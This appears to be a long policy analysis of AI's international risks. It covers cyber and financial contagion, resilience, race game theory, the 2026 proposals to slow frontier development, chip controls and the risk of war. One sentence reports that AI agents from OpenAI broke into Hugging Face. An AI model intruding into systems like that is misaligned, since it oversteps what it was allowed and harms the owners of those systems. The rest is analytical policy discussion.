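AI could spread financial trouble between countries if it helped criminals attack a bank or a company that many banks rely on. This can happen without AI, as in November 2023, when a ransomware attack on the New York arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, disrupted trading in US government bonds. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a 2024 International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. They expect AI to make such events more frequent, because the number of attacks has been limited mainly by a shortage of skilled hackers. That is plausible, but the IMF's figure predates the AI-assisted campaigns described above, so it is not evidence that AI has made matters worse.

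The AI industry's debts could also spread financial trouble across borders. Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds in 2026. The Bank of England warned that the complexity of this financing makes financial stress in one area more likely to spread. If American data centres earned less than investors expected, British lenders and pension funds could lose money even if no AI model had caused harm.

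Governments have more experience of protecting themselves here. They can make banks hold more capital, limit how much they lend to one industry and require backups for essential suppliers. National rules can keep a country's banks open during a foreign crisis. No Canadian bank failed in the crisis of 2008, partly because of strict domestic rules. But these rules can't protect exporters from a fall in demand, and Canada still had a recession because its biggest customer, the United States, was buying less.

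### Where defence depends on foreigners

Even a country that does everything right at home uses software maintained elsewhere. A flaw in PHP or Linux exposes users in every country, and one fix can protect them all once they install it. In July 2025, according to Woodward and Rogoyski, a Google AI agent found a critical flaw in SQLite, a database program, that only attackers had known about. Developers fixed it before anyone could exploit it. SQLite is in phones and browsers everywhere, so an American company's model also protected people in countries with no frontier models of their own.

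Software fixes may soon come faster than many organisations can install them. The Record reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, has warned of a "patch wave", a rush of updates as AI exposes flaws that had gone unnoticed for years. A government can help its hospitals install updates quickly, but it can't do this for the foreign companies that store the hospitals' data or run their software.

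Defenders also need people who find software flaws to tell the developers before attackers find out, and sometimes those people work for a company in a rival country. In November 2021 an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, free software used in many business systems, to the American foundation that maintains it. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud division because the company had not promptly told the ministry. The report had helped protect American companies, but the suspension gave Chinese companies a reason to be less willing to help foreign developers in this way.

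Allies can keep flaws secret too. The US National Security Agency knew of a serious flaw in Microsoft Windows and used it for spying, until somebody stole and published the agency's tools. In May 2017 the WannaCry attack, which Britain and the United States later blamed on North Korea, used the same flaw and disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Britain could not control the American decision to keep the flaw secret, but Microsoft had released a fix two months before the attack, so the hospitals could have prevented most of the damage themselves.

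AI has added another kind of dependence, because the best defensive models are American. Over two weeks, AISI used a range of frontier models to search a copy of its own research platform for mistakes in its security settings, and found and fixed several real problems. The export order of June 2026 showed how quickly a foreign government can cut off access to such models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the French president warned afterwards that European governments could not build on models that somebody might switch off overnight. A country without access, like an underfunded organisation with old equipment, faces attackers who have AI while its own defenders have little.

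Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that such countries negotiate guarantees of access, pool their resources with neighbours and keep open-weight models in reserve. A foreign government cannot order the removal of open models already on a country's own computers, though China could stop releasing new ones openly. Banning open models at home would harm law-abiding defenders more than foreign attackers, who could still download them.

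### Resilience instead of containment

A government can also accept that some attacks will succeed and try to limit the damage. Hospitals can practise working without computers and keep backups that an intruder can't reach. Power companies can separate the systems that control their equipment from office email, and health services can stockpile masks and medicines. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) calls for urgent investment in resilience and warns that Britain faces AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

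Defensive measures such as good backups work whichever model the attacker used and wherever it came from, which is a considerable advantage over trying to watch or restrain every possible source of harm. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, points out that nuclear arsenals belong to a handful of states and stay in known places, unlike most AI risk. A hotline between two capitals is little help against a criminal with a downloaded model.

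Resilience can reduce harm as much as a longer lead over attackers. The harm during a dangerous period is roughly its length in months multiplied by the monthly number of successful attacks and the average damage from each. If defenders are exposed for two months, with 100 successful attacks a month that cost £1 million each, the total is £200 million. Export controls that shortened the exposure to one month would halve that total, and so would backups that let victims recover at half the cost. The backups would also keep working after a rival caught up.

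The organisations that most need this protection are often the least able to pay for it, and the same is true of some countries. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency. Richer countries have an interest in helping such governments, because attackers can use a badly defended network to reach a better defended one. Resilience also works only for harms that a country can recover from. A hospital can restore its records after an attack, but deaths from an engineered pandemic are irreversible, so for harms of that kind a government still has to rely on prevention, much of which happens abroad.

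## Is it any use for one country to slow down alone?

A country that leads in AI can make everyone somewhat safer by slowing down alone, but it can't gain more time than the length of its lead. A rival may also benefit from the delay. Whether restraint is worth that drawback depends largely on how the dangers add up when several countries race, which nobody has been able to measure.

### Why a state undercounts a shared risk

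Suppose a government is considering a crash programme to build more powerful AI. The programme has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster in which the country and a rival would each lose 100 points on some scale of national welfare, so each has an expected loss of 10 points. If the programme also gives the country an advantage that transfers 15 points to it from the rival, the country has an expected gain of 5 points, and its government has a reason to proceed. The rival has an expected loss of 25 points, so the two countries together have an expected loss of 20.

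The government has calculated correctly, but it has counted only the damage to its own country. If the disaster also took 100 points from each of fifty other countries, its answer would not change. Pollution works the same way, since a factory owner breathes only a little of the smoke.

### One race, two results

The rival now has the same choice. A state that races alone still takes 15 points of advantage from the other. If both race, the advantages cancel and the risk of disaster is 20 per cent. Each state still loses 100 points in a disaster.

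The result depends on how much of that risk a single racer creates. Each racer might add 10 percentage points, for example if accidents could happen separately in each country's laboratories. Or a single racer might create all 20 points, for example if one uncontrollable system would be as dangerous as two.

| State A | State B | A's result if each racer adds 10 points of risk | A's result if one racer brings all 20 |
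|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | −5 |
| Holds back | Races | −25 | −35 |
| Races | Races | −20 | −20 |

If each racer adds 10 points, A and B face a prisoner's dilemma. A does better by racing, whatever B does. It gets 5 instead of 0 if B holds back, and −20 instead of −25 if B races. The same is true for B, so both race and get −20, although both would have got 0 by holding back.

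If one racer is enough to create the full 20-point risk, A does better to hold back when B does, because the 15-point advantage from racing is smaller than the 20-point loss from the risk. But if B races, A should race too, since the risk is there anyway and racing keeps A from falling behind. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to hold back. With these numbers, A should hold back only if it thinks B is more than 75 per cent likely to do the same. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, likewise argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is constrained too.

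In the prisoner's dilemma, A can halve the risk by holding back alone, but it loses 5 points and B gains 25. In the assurance game, where cooperation has better prospects, holding back alone loses A 15 points and leaves the risk at 20 per cent.

Slowing down alone could still persuade the other state to stop. If A stops first and B can see it, B does best to stop too in the assurance game but to race in the prisoner's dilemma. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, recommends something close to this in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate a joint slowdown. If the talks fail and China is determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it can without losing. That fallback matters because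 A gets −35 only if it keeps holding back while B races.

With different numbers, a country can benefit from restraint even if its rival keeps racing. If each racer adds 10 points of risk but the advantage is worth only 8, A does better by holding back whatever B does. Something like this happened in November 1969, when President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without waiting for a treaty. The United States already had nuclear weapons, so it gave up little. The Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly expanded its own programme, but Nixon's decision had not depended on Soviet restraint.

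Governments need little bargaining to agree on restraint that each already favors. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a limit on the role of AI that both governments already thought wise for their own reasons, so they negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement.

### What the race models assume

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, presents a more general version of this game. Two countries choose between normal and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military tasks. The country that develops AGI first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. If only one accelerates,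 the other still has a probability x, less than one half, of finishing first.

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is greater than c, the harm from the danger, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is less, they are in a coordination game with the same structure as the assurance game above. For example, if A is 100, B is 50 and x is 0.2, accelerating is worth 15 points, so cooperation is stable if c is 20 but not if c is 10.

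This result assumes that one accelerating country brings the whole danger. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two were more dangerous than one. In the table, separate risks produce a prisoner's dilemma even though each state would lose 20 from the total risk and the prize is worth only 15. The RAND model also assumes that both governments see the same dangers and that one of them will certainly build AGI.

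In another version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, they can both stay cautious as long as this earns them more in the meantime than if both raced. That condition is hard to meet because faster development usually gives companies better products to sell.

Boris Babic and Brian Wong write in Fortune (2026) that global AI competition looks more like a stag hunt than a race. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier development is the rational choice for each state. They are right about the assurance game, where neither state gains by breaking away. In the prisoner's dilemma, both states still prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race, but each can gain 5 points by cheating, so they need a way to enforce the bargain.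 Martin and Kelly (2026) contend in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders could verify and audit limits on development, which would help with enforcement if they are correct.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts from a prisoner's dilemma and concludes that the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, even though cooperation would bring the most growth. Much of the disagreement between Root and the optimists therefore comes from the payoffs they assume.

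Nobody knows the real payoffs, so governments' beliefs about them matter a great deal. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which places a very high value on coming first. They judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If they are right, an American sprint to get there first could start a race. They want the United States to improve safety on its own as well as through cooperation.

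### How a lead pays for safety

A country can usually choose how much to slow down, not just whether to race or stop. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that each choose a safety level between 0 and 1, the probability that their AI will be safe if they win. Each unit of safety reduces a team's speed by one unit. The model also includes a level of enmity, from 0, where a team does not mind a rival winning safely, to 1, where it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

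When two teams know each other's abilities, the leader can maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the follower would rather reduce its own safety and overtake it than let it win. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 at full enmity and 0.6 at half that enmity. With no lead, it is zero.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and greater enmity can increase the danger. So can knowing more about each other's abilities, because a team that discovers a close rival becomes less careful. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager qualified this in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). In their model, teams take more risks when they learn they are close, but can take fewer when they learn they are far apart. Making everyone's abilities public is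 usually safer than letting each team know only its own, except when even a tiny lead almost guarantees victory. Published tests that put China only months behind might therefore make American developers less careful, if they think a small lead will be decisive.

Judging by these models, slowing down alone is least risky for a leader that is well ahead. A truce is more useful in a close race. An article in Lawfare argues that rivals competing for powerful military technology have more reason to cooperate the closer the contest is, since both could then get the technology at about the same time and preserve the balance of power.

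### Does safety have to cost speed?

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it never became law. Supporters warned that without the ban the United States would lose the AI race to China. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that giving up regulation for speed makes sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow developers down, and getting ahead without safeguards makes the country safer. Abiri thinks all three assumptions are false.

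Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9 per cent to 2 per cent in thirteen months. That was good reason not to expect a lead of many years, though later tests still found a gap of several months. A short lead makes winning the race less valuable, but it also gives a cautious leader less time to slow down before rivals catch up.

Abiri is more convincing in arguing that rules do little harm to competitiveness. He cites a review of research on environmental regulation, which found that the effects on competitiveness were generally small. Many AI safety rules would also have small effects. Suppose a law made American developers use a tenth of their compute for testing. By the formula used earlier for chip controls, log R / log g with g at 6.25, this would shorten their lead by about three weeks. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race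 With China* makes the related argument that the quality of large models depends mainly on compute, so America's advantage in compute carries over to its models.

The United States can sometimes make AI safer without giving up its lead. University of Technology Sydney's *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (2026) argues that the country has a security interest in AI safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. But a rule meant to delay the country's AI development would reduce its lead.

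### Where acting alone works

A country that is ahead in AI can delay a danger for the whole world by up to the length of its lead. If the United States is six months ahead of China and delays a dangerous kind of model by four months, the model arrives four months later everywhere. If it delays by twelve months, China builds the model after six, so the world gets only a six-month delay and the United States loses its lead.

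Restraint by one developer also reduces the risk more when there are few developers. Suppose each developer independently has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster. With two developers, the total risk is 19 per cent, and it falls to 10 per cent if one of them stops. With ten developers, it falls only from 65 per cent to 61 per cent if one stops.

If a risk depends only on the least careful developer, as a pure weakest-link risk does, a more careful developer can't reduce it by slowing down. But the weakest link can be a leading laboratory. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, came from OpenAI. A lapse with a very capable model can do more damage than a worse lapse with a weak one, so the leader may be the most dangerous developer even if it is more careful than the others. In that case, the leader reduces the risk by slowing down, until another developer has an equally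 capable model.

One country's rules can also spread through its market. Companies that sell in the European Union often find it cheaper to follow European rules everywhere than to make two versions of a product, a pattern the legal scholar Anu Bradford called the Brussels Effect. In 2018, for example, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to customers worldwide.

A rule spreads in this way only if a company can't easily treat each market differently. xAI was able to do so with sexualised deepfakes, which it blocked only in countries where they were illegal. Rules about training should spread more easily, because a developer usually trains a large model once for all its customers. If a country with a big market required a safety test during training, foreign customers would benefit too.

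The EU has tried this with its AI Act, which covers foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Chatham House thinks the strategy "has failed to launch", partly because Europe has few frontier developers and makes few chips, which leads critics to say Europe has little at stake. But the Brussels Effect depends on customers rather than home-grown companies. The EU's privacy law changed how American companies operated even though Europe had no equivalent of Google or Facebook.

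A bigger problem is that companies can keep their products out of a regulated market. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold its next image-capable Llama models from the EU because it found the rules too unpredictable. Market rules also have less influence over Chinese laboratories that earn most of their money at home, and may not cover models that a company uses only internally.

A law's definition of a dangerous model can also let followers escape. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Moonshot's Kimi K2 took only about a third of that. The EU can still designate such a model individually, but a compute threshold catches fewer models as training becomes more efficient.

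Safety methods may spread most easily, since a rival can adopt a good one without slowing down. In December 1962 an American defence official, John McNaughton, publicly described the electronic locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. American officials hoped the Soviet Union would install similar locks. They did not need an agreement, because each side was safer if the other's weapons had locks.

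Amodei has made getting other companies to copy responsible practices central to Anthropic's strategy, under the name "Race to the Top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains that he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. Those companies then become more interested in the practice. There is some evidence that safety practices spread. Anthropic published a policy in September 2023 that tied safeguards to its models' dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable frameworks over the next eight months, though they may have had other reasons.

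Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic also pushes its competitors to build powerful AI faster, and that its safety practices are not good enough to justify this. Amodei admits that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. Recruitment also mostly influences companies that compete for the same people, so it probably has more effect in San Francisco than in Beijing. Moonshot did deliberately weaken Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write exploits before releasing it, but nobody outside the company knows whether American examples influenced that decision.

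### The 2026 proposals to slow down

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI's capabilities. The blogger Noah Smith, introducing the Institute for Progress' *Should we pace AI self-improvement?*, suggests the extra time could go into better security around biology laboratories and better alignment, the work of making AI do what its developers intend.

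Dean Ball, a policy analyst who signed the letter, says in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most signatories he knows have in mind a temporary slowdown, and that progress would still be much faster than today. The main worry is recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before, although its chief executive had called for a slowdown.

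In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its employees have, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of work on alignment, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

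The November 30 essay turned this into an outline for American law. The law would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. It would also impose a waiting period of "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" on each significantly more capable frontier model, during which the developer could not use that model to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

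This would be much less restrictive than a pause. The developer could keep using its older models to train new ones, and the waiting rule would not stop it from selling the new models immediately. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow over time and that the company has pushed back its next model. Lifland puts the delay to that model's training at six weeks.

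Lifland's group has modelled how much time these measures would buy:

| Measure | Estimated delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Estimated delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

The estimates for the longer wait rest on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. By the same modelling, the six-week delay to training postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. All these figures are medians from a wide range of possible outcomes, so they are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates. Even so, two to five months is far short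 of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

If Anthropic slows down alone, it loses ground to OpenAI and Google, but an American law could make all three slow down. The law would end the prisoner's dilemma between American companies by punishing any that didn't comply, which no government can do in the race between countries. Such a law is easier to enforce because there are few leading American developers.

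Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company asking for a slowdown is the one winning the race, and objects to letting the industry police itself. This is a good reason for the government to decide how long a slowdown lasts, but a weaker reason to oppose one, since Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose companies were behind, responded favourably to the September proposal. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, nevertheless reports that Amodei's proposals had a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

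### Would China gain?

The main objection to an American waiting period is that Chinese developers would not have to observe it. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei answers that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei supports three bills, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. American restraint would then depend on keeping technology from China.

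If the American lead is six months, which is within the range of recent estimates, a two-month delay would leave four months. The higher estimates of the delay, 3.5 to 5 months, would leave only 1 to 2.5 months.

If China's progress depends partly on American research and models, an American delay would slow China too, and the American lead would shrink by less than the length of the delay. For example, if China were delayed by half as long as the United States, a five-month American delay would shorten the lead by two and a half months. Nobody knows how much of a delay would carry over to China, but the share is probably falling as Chinese laboratories do more of their own research.

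Export controls could make up some of the loss. By the same formula, Washington would have to cut China's compute by about a quarter, on top of the effect of existing controls, to regain two months of its lead, and by more than half to regain five. Controls also take time to work, whereas the wait would start to shrink the US lead immediately.

The objection is stronger if AI research speeds up. The formula implies that if both countries progress twice as fast, the follower's delay in months halves. A 90-day wait then uses up twice the share of the lead, though it also holds back twice as much progress. If an American developer sold access to a new model during the wait and failed to block its use for AI research, foreign developers might use it for that purpose before its maker could.

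These calculations treat any loss of the lead as a gain for China. But in the assurance game, China also loses from an AI disaster and would rather hold back if it expected the United States to do the same. The United States could help create that expectation by waiting publicly and having outside evaluators confirm it. The wait would be short enough to abandon if China ignored it.

However, China may not see mutual restraint as fair. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Suppose being held there lowers China's payoff by 10 points. In the assurance game, it would then get −10 by holding back alongside the United States and −5 by racing alone, so it would race. Salib concludes that Washington must be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal. That threat would make racing less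 attractive to China. A deal that let China catch up could also change its choice, but Amodei would be unlikely to accept one.

Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, because researchers are more than a year or two away from knowing how to make superintelligent AI safe. If Lifland is right, the United States would use up its lead long before it solved the problem, even if it wasted none of that time.

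## Does withholding AI from a rival make conflict more or less likely?

Withholding AI from a rival makes conflict more likely if the rival concludes that it is about to fall behind for good. There is little sign of that yet. China has answered American chip controls with its own export limits on rare earths and metals such as gallium, and in September 2026, with the chip controls still in force, the two governments agreed to hold talks about AI. The risk could grow greatly if AI became powerful enough to decide a conflict between great powers, but this is mostly theory, because the historical evidence concerns other technologies and the wargames are few and mostly small.

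### The security dilemma

In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe. The other state responds, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a fight. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in a 1978 article, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Neighbours have little to fear from a fortress, which can't invade anyone, but they have to guess the purpose of a tank division because it can defend or attack.

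Chip controls cannot deny China the military uses of AI without denying it the civilian ones, because the same chips can train models for hospitals, hackers and missile designers. So here too, Chinese leaders cannot tell from the rules alone whether the United States wants to protect itself or to keep China weak. American officials have sometimes encouraged the second reading. In September 2022, three weeks before the first big chip controls, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies.

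Denial is also more hostile than most of the measures Jervis considered. Buying tanks for defence makes a neighbour less safe as a side effect, whereas withholding chips is intended to leave a rival with less. If the aim is to hold the rival back, the two states have a conflict of interest that explaining the policy better won't remove. Shielding is much less provocative because measures such as repairing a hospital's network don't threaten other states.

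The most worrying historical case of denial is the American oil embargo on Japan. In July 1941 the United States froze Japanese assets to restrain Japan after it moved troops into southern Indochina. The freeze soon cut off American oil, which had been roughly four-fifths of Japan's supply, and the Japanese navy had reserves for perhaps two years. Japanese leaders expected their country to grow weaker every month, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor.

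A chip shortage is a much slower threat than the 1941 oil embargo on Japan. Without oil, Japan's navy would have stopped moving, whereas the chip controls have probably set Chinese models back by months. Japan was also already at war in China, and the United States did not yet have nuclear weapons. COCOM kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc for more than forty years without provoking a war. Denial seems most dangerous when the target expects a fast, irreversible decline and thinks it can still prevent it.

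### Fear of falling behind for good

Suppose a state puts the cost of acting now at 30 and the loss from a rival's decisive lead at 100. Acting could mean anything from sabotage to bombing. If it would certainly remove the danger, the state prefers to act once it thinks the decisive lead is more than 30 per cent likely. If it might fail, the state needs to be surer that the lead is coming:

| Chance that acting would work | How likely the decisive lead must be before the state prefers to act |
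|---|---|
| 100 per cent | More than 30 per cent |
| 75 per cent | More than 40 per cent |
| 50 per cent | More than 60 per cent |
| 30 per cent or less | It never prefers to act |

If acting carries a serious risk of nuclear war, the expected harm from acting may exceed 100. In that case, the state should not act even if it is certain that it will fall behind.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) divides the fear of an American lead into three claims, each of which a rival may doubt: that AI can give a country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on track to get one, and that it would use one to threaten the rival's survival. Suppose China thinks each claim is 60 per cent likely, given the ones before it. It would then put the chance of all three at about 22 per cent, below the 30 per cent threshold at which an attack that was sure to work becomes worthwhile. If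 new chip controls persuade China that the United States is 90 per cent likely to gain the advantage, the combined chance rises to 32 per cent, which is above the threshold. The United States could bring it back to 22 per cent by persuading China that there was only a 40 per cent chance it would abuse its lead.

Patell and Guest call that kind of reassurance "restraint", although it doesn't require a country to slow its AI development. They see two main difficulties. A promise that looks harmful to break today might do little harm to a country that breaks it once it has overwhelming power, and a later president may not share the intentions of the one who made it. They think reassurance is very hard if everyone is certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage, but more practical if rivals are unsure. In the example, reassurance only has to make China somewhat less afraid, even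 if China still doesn't completely trust the United States.

States have usually held back from preventive war against nuclear programmes. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it alone had the atomic bomb. The Kennedy administration considered attacking China's nuclear programme and asked for Soviet views, but China tested its first bomb in 1964 without interference. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, but China and the United States both do.

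*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* reaches a similar judgement about AGI by examining three scenarios. It concludes that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state from gaining one. This makes the leader the more likely attacker, and a government that has spent years withholding chips to protect its lead might consider force when withholding them is no longer enough. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends that American officials hold an exercise to test when and how they might intervene to stop China from developing AGI.

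Rendall and colleagues give a more psychological reason to doubt that preventive war is near. They think leaders with no experience of superintelligence will probably dismiss it as science fiction, though this could change if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. China's leaders do not seem to expect that soon. CNAS finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is less central there than in Silicon Valley. Mazarr, of the research organisation RAND, reads most reports on Chinese official thinking the same way in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, and says Chinese experts see a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

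Wargames give some evidence of how people reason once they believe a lead in AI would be decisive. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of Two Moonshots, a RAND game in which the players advised an imaginary US president. They first learned that China had begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses. Those who worried more about safety were more willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. However, all the players took the American side, so the game gives little evidence of how Chinese leaders would behave.

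Another game, Intelligence Rising, does include rival governments. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports that it typically has four teams, which play governments and technology companies. According to its developers, who drew on 43 games, governments that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". Because the game's rules assume that such AI is possible, the result shows how players act on that belief but is not evidence of whether the belief is right.

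### Could AI undo nuclear deterrence?

A state that is sure it could retaliate with nuclear weapons has less to fear from a rival's lead in AI. The fear is that the rival might use AI to find the state's submarines and mobile missile launchers, guide a first strike against them and help missile defences shoot down missiles fired by any that survived.

The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI will end nuclear deterrence. In Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that states could take countermeasures that even a superintelligent AI would struggle to overcome. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani also think AI is unlikely to end deterrence. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez, they point out that even a first strike that destroyed 95 per cent of a country's warheads would leave it able to inflict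 unacceptable damage in return. China, which had about 600 warheads in 2025 by public estimates, would still have 30. An attacker would need to do far better than that on its first attempt, with a system it could never have tested in a real war.

This is a strong argument against expecting a successful first strike, but it does less to rule out a crisis. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire. Such a government might build more missiles, put them on higher alert or prepare to launch as soon as its radars detected an attack. China has been expanding its arsenal and, according to the Pentagon, moving towards launching on warning. It started before the October 2022 chip controls, so they cannot be the original cause, but they may have given Chinese planners another reason to continue.

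AI could also leave leaders less time to decide. A missile takes about half an hour to fly between China and the United States, and officials need part of that time to confirm the attack. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a common worry about "flash wars", in which automated systems would react to each other faster than people could intervene. Rendall and colleagues think that automated launch decisions might appeal most to a weaker state that is losing ground. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system in the 1980s to help launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders.

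On this reasoning, denial could make China feel weaker and so push it towards automation. Denial could also deprive the Chinese armed forces of good automated systems, but probably not for long. A system that sorts radar data and recommends a response should need far fewer chips than training a frontier model does, and smugglers have already brought hundreds of thousands of chips into China. Both governments have said that people should stay in control of nuclear weapons, which is somewhat reassuring as long as they keep to it.

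All of this is theory, apart from the Soviet precedent and the Cold War. American and Soviet planners looked for ways to win a nuclear war, as Mazarr notes, but senior political leaders always recognised that a large nuclear strike would be futile.

### Taiwan's chip plants

TSMC makes most of the world's leading AI chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war would probably wreck the plants. As long as China needed their best chips, it had an economic reason not to attack Taiwan.

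The NonZero Newsletter argues that chip controls have weakened this deterrent, because China now gets few of the most valuable chips while the United States and its allies get many. If the United States came close to AGI and was clearly ahead, China could even want to disable the plants. If the plants supplied American companies with 80 units of computing power a year and Chinese companies with 20, China would lose 20 units by destroying them but close a yearly gap of 60. If each side got 50, China would gain no advantage by destroying them.

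The controls may also lower the danger. They make the plants less rewarding to capture, because China could not keep them running for long without Dutch machines, Japanese materials and American software. If the controls hold back Chinese military AI, they also make an invasion harder. China still buys Taiwanese chips that the controls do not cover, for products such as phones and cars, and would lose that supply in a war.

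The controls therefore probably make the plants less attractive to capture and more attractive to destroy. This is worrying because destroying a chip plant is much easier than capturing one intact. Gaps in the controls reduce the effect, because the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies smuggle in or rent in Malaysia mostly come from TSMC, and those companies would suffer if production stopped. If the November 2026 rule on data centres abroad works as intended, China will lose less from a halt in production.

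A shortage of chips might influence when China acted against Taiwan or what it attacked, but it is unlikely to be the main reason for a war. China's claim to the island is political, and the two had serious military crises in 1954, 1958 and 1995, long before anyone cared about AI chips. No state is known to have attacked a chip industry to slow a rival's AI. In the game Intelligence Rising, disruptions to the chip supply chain slowed AI without stopping it, and its developers judged them destabilising. If that is right, a Chinese attack on Taiwan's chip plants would expose China to the losses of a war without ending the American AI programme.

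### Attackers who are hard to identify

A government that can't tell who attacked it may retaliate against the wrong country. When only a few American and Chinese laboratories have models capable of a certain kind of attack, investigators have a short list of suspects. Once an open-weight model can do the same, the list includes every criminal group and small state with enough hardware.

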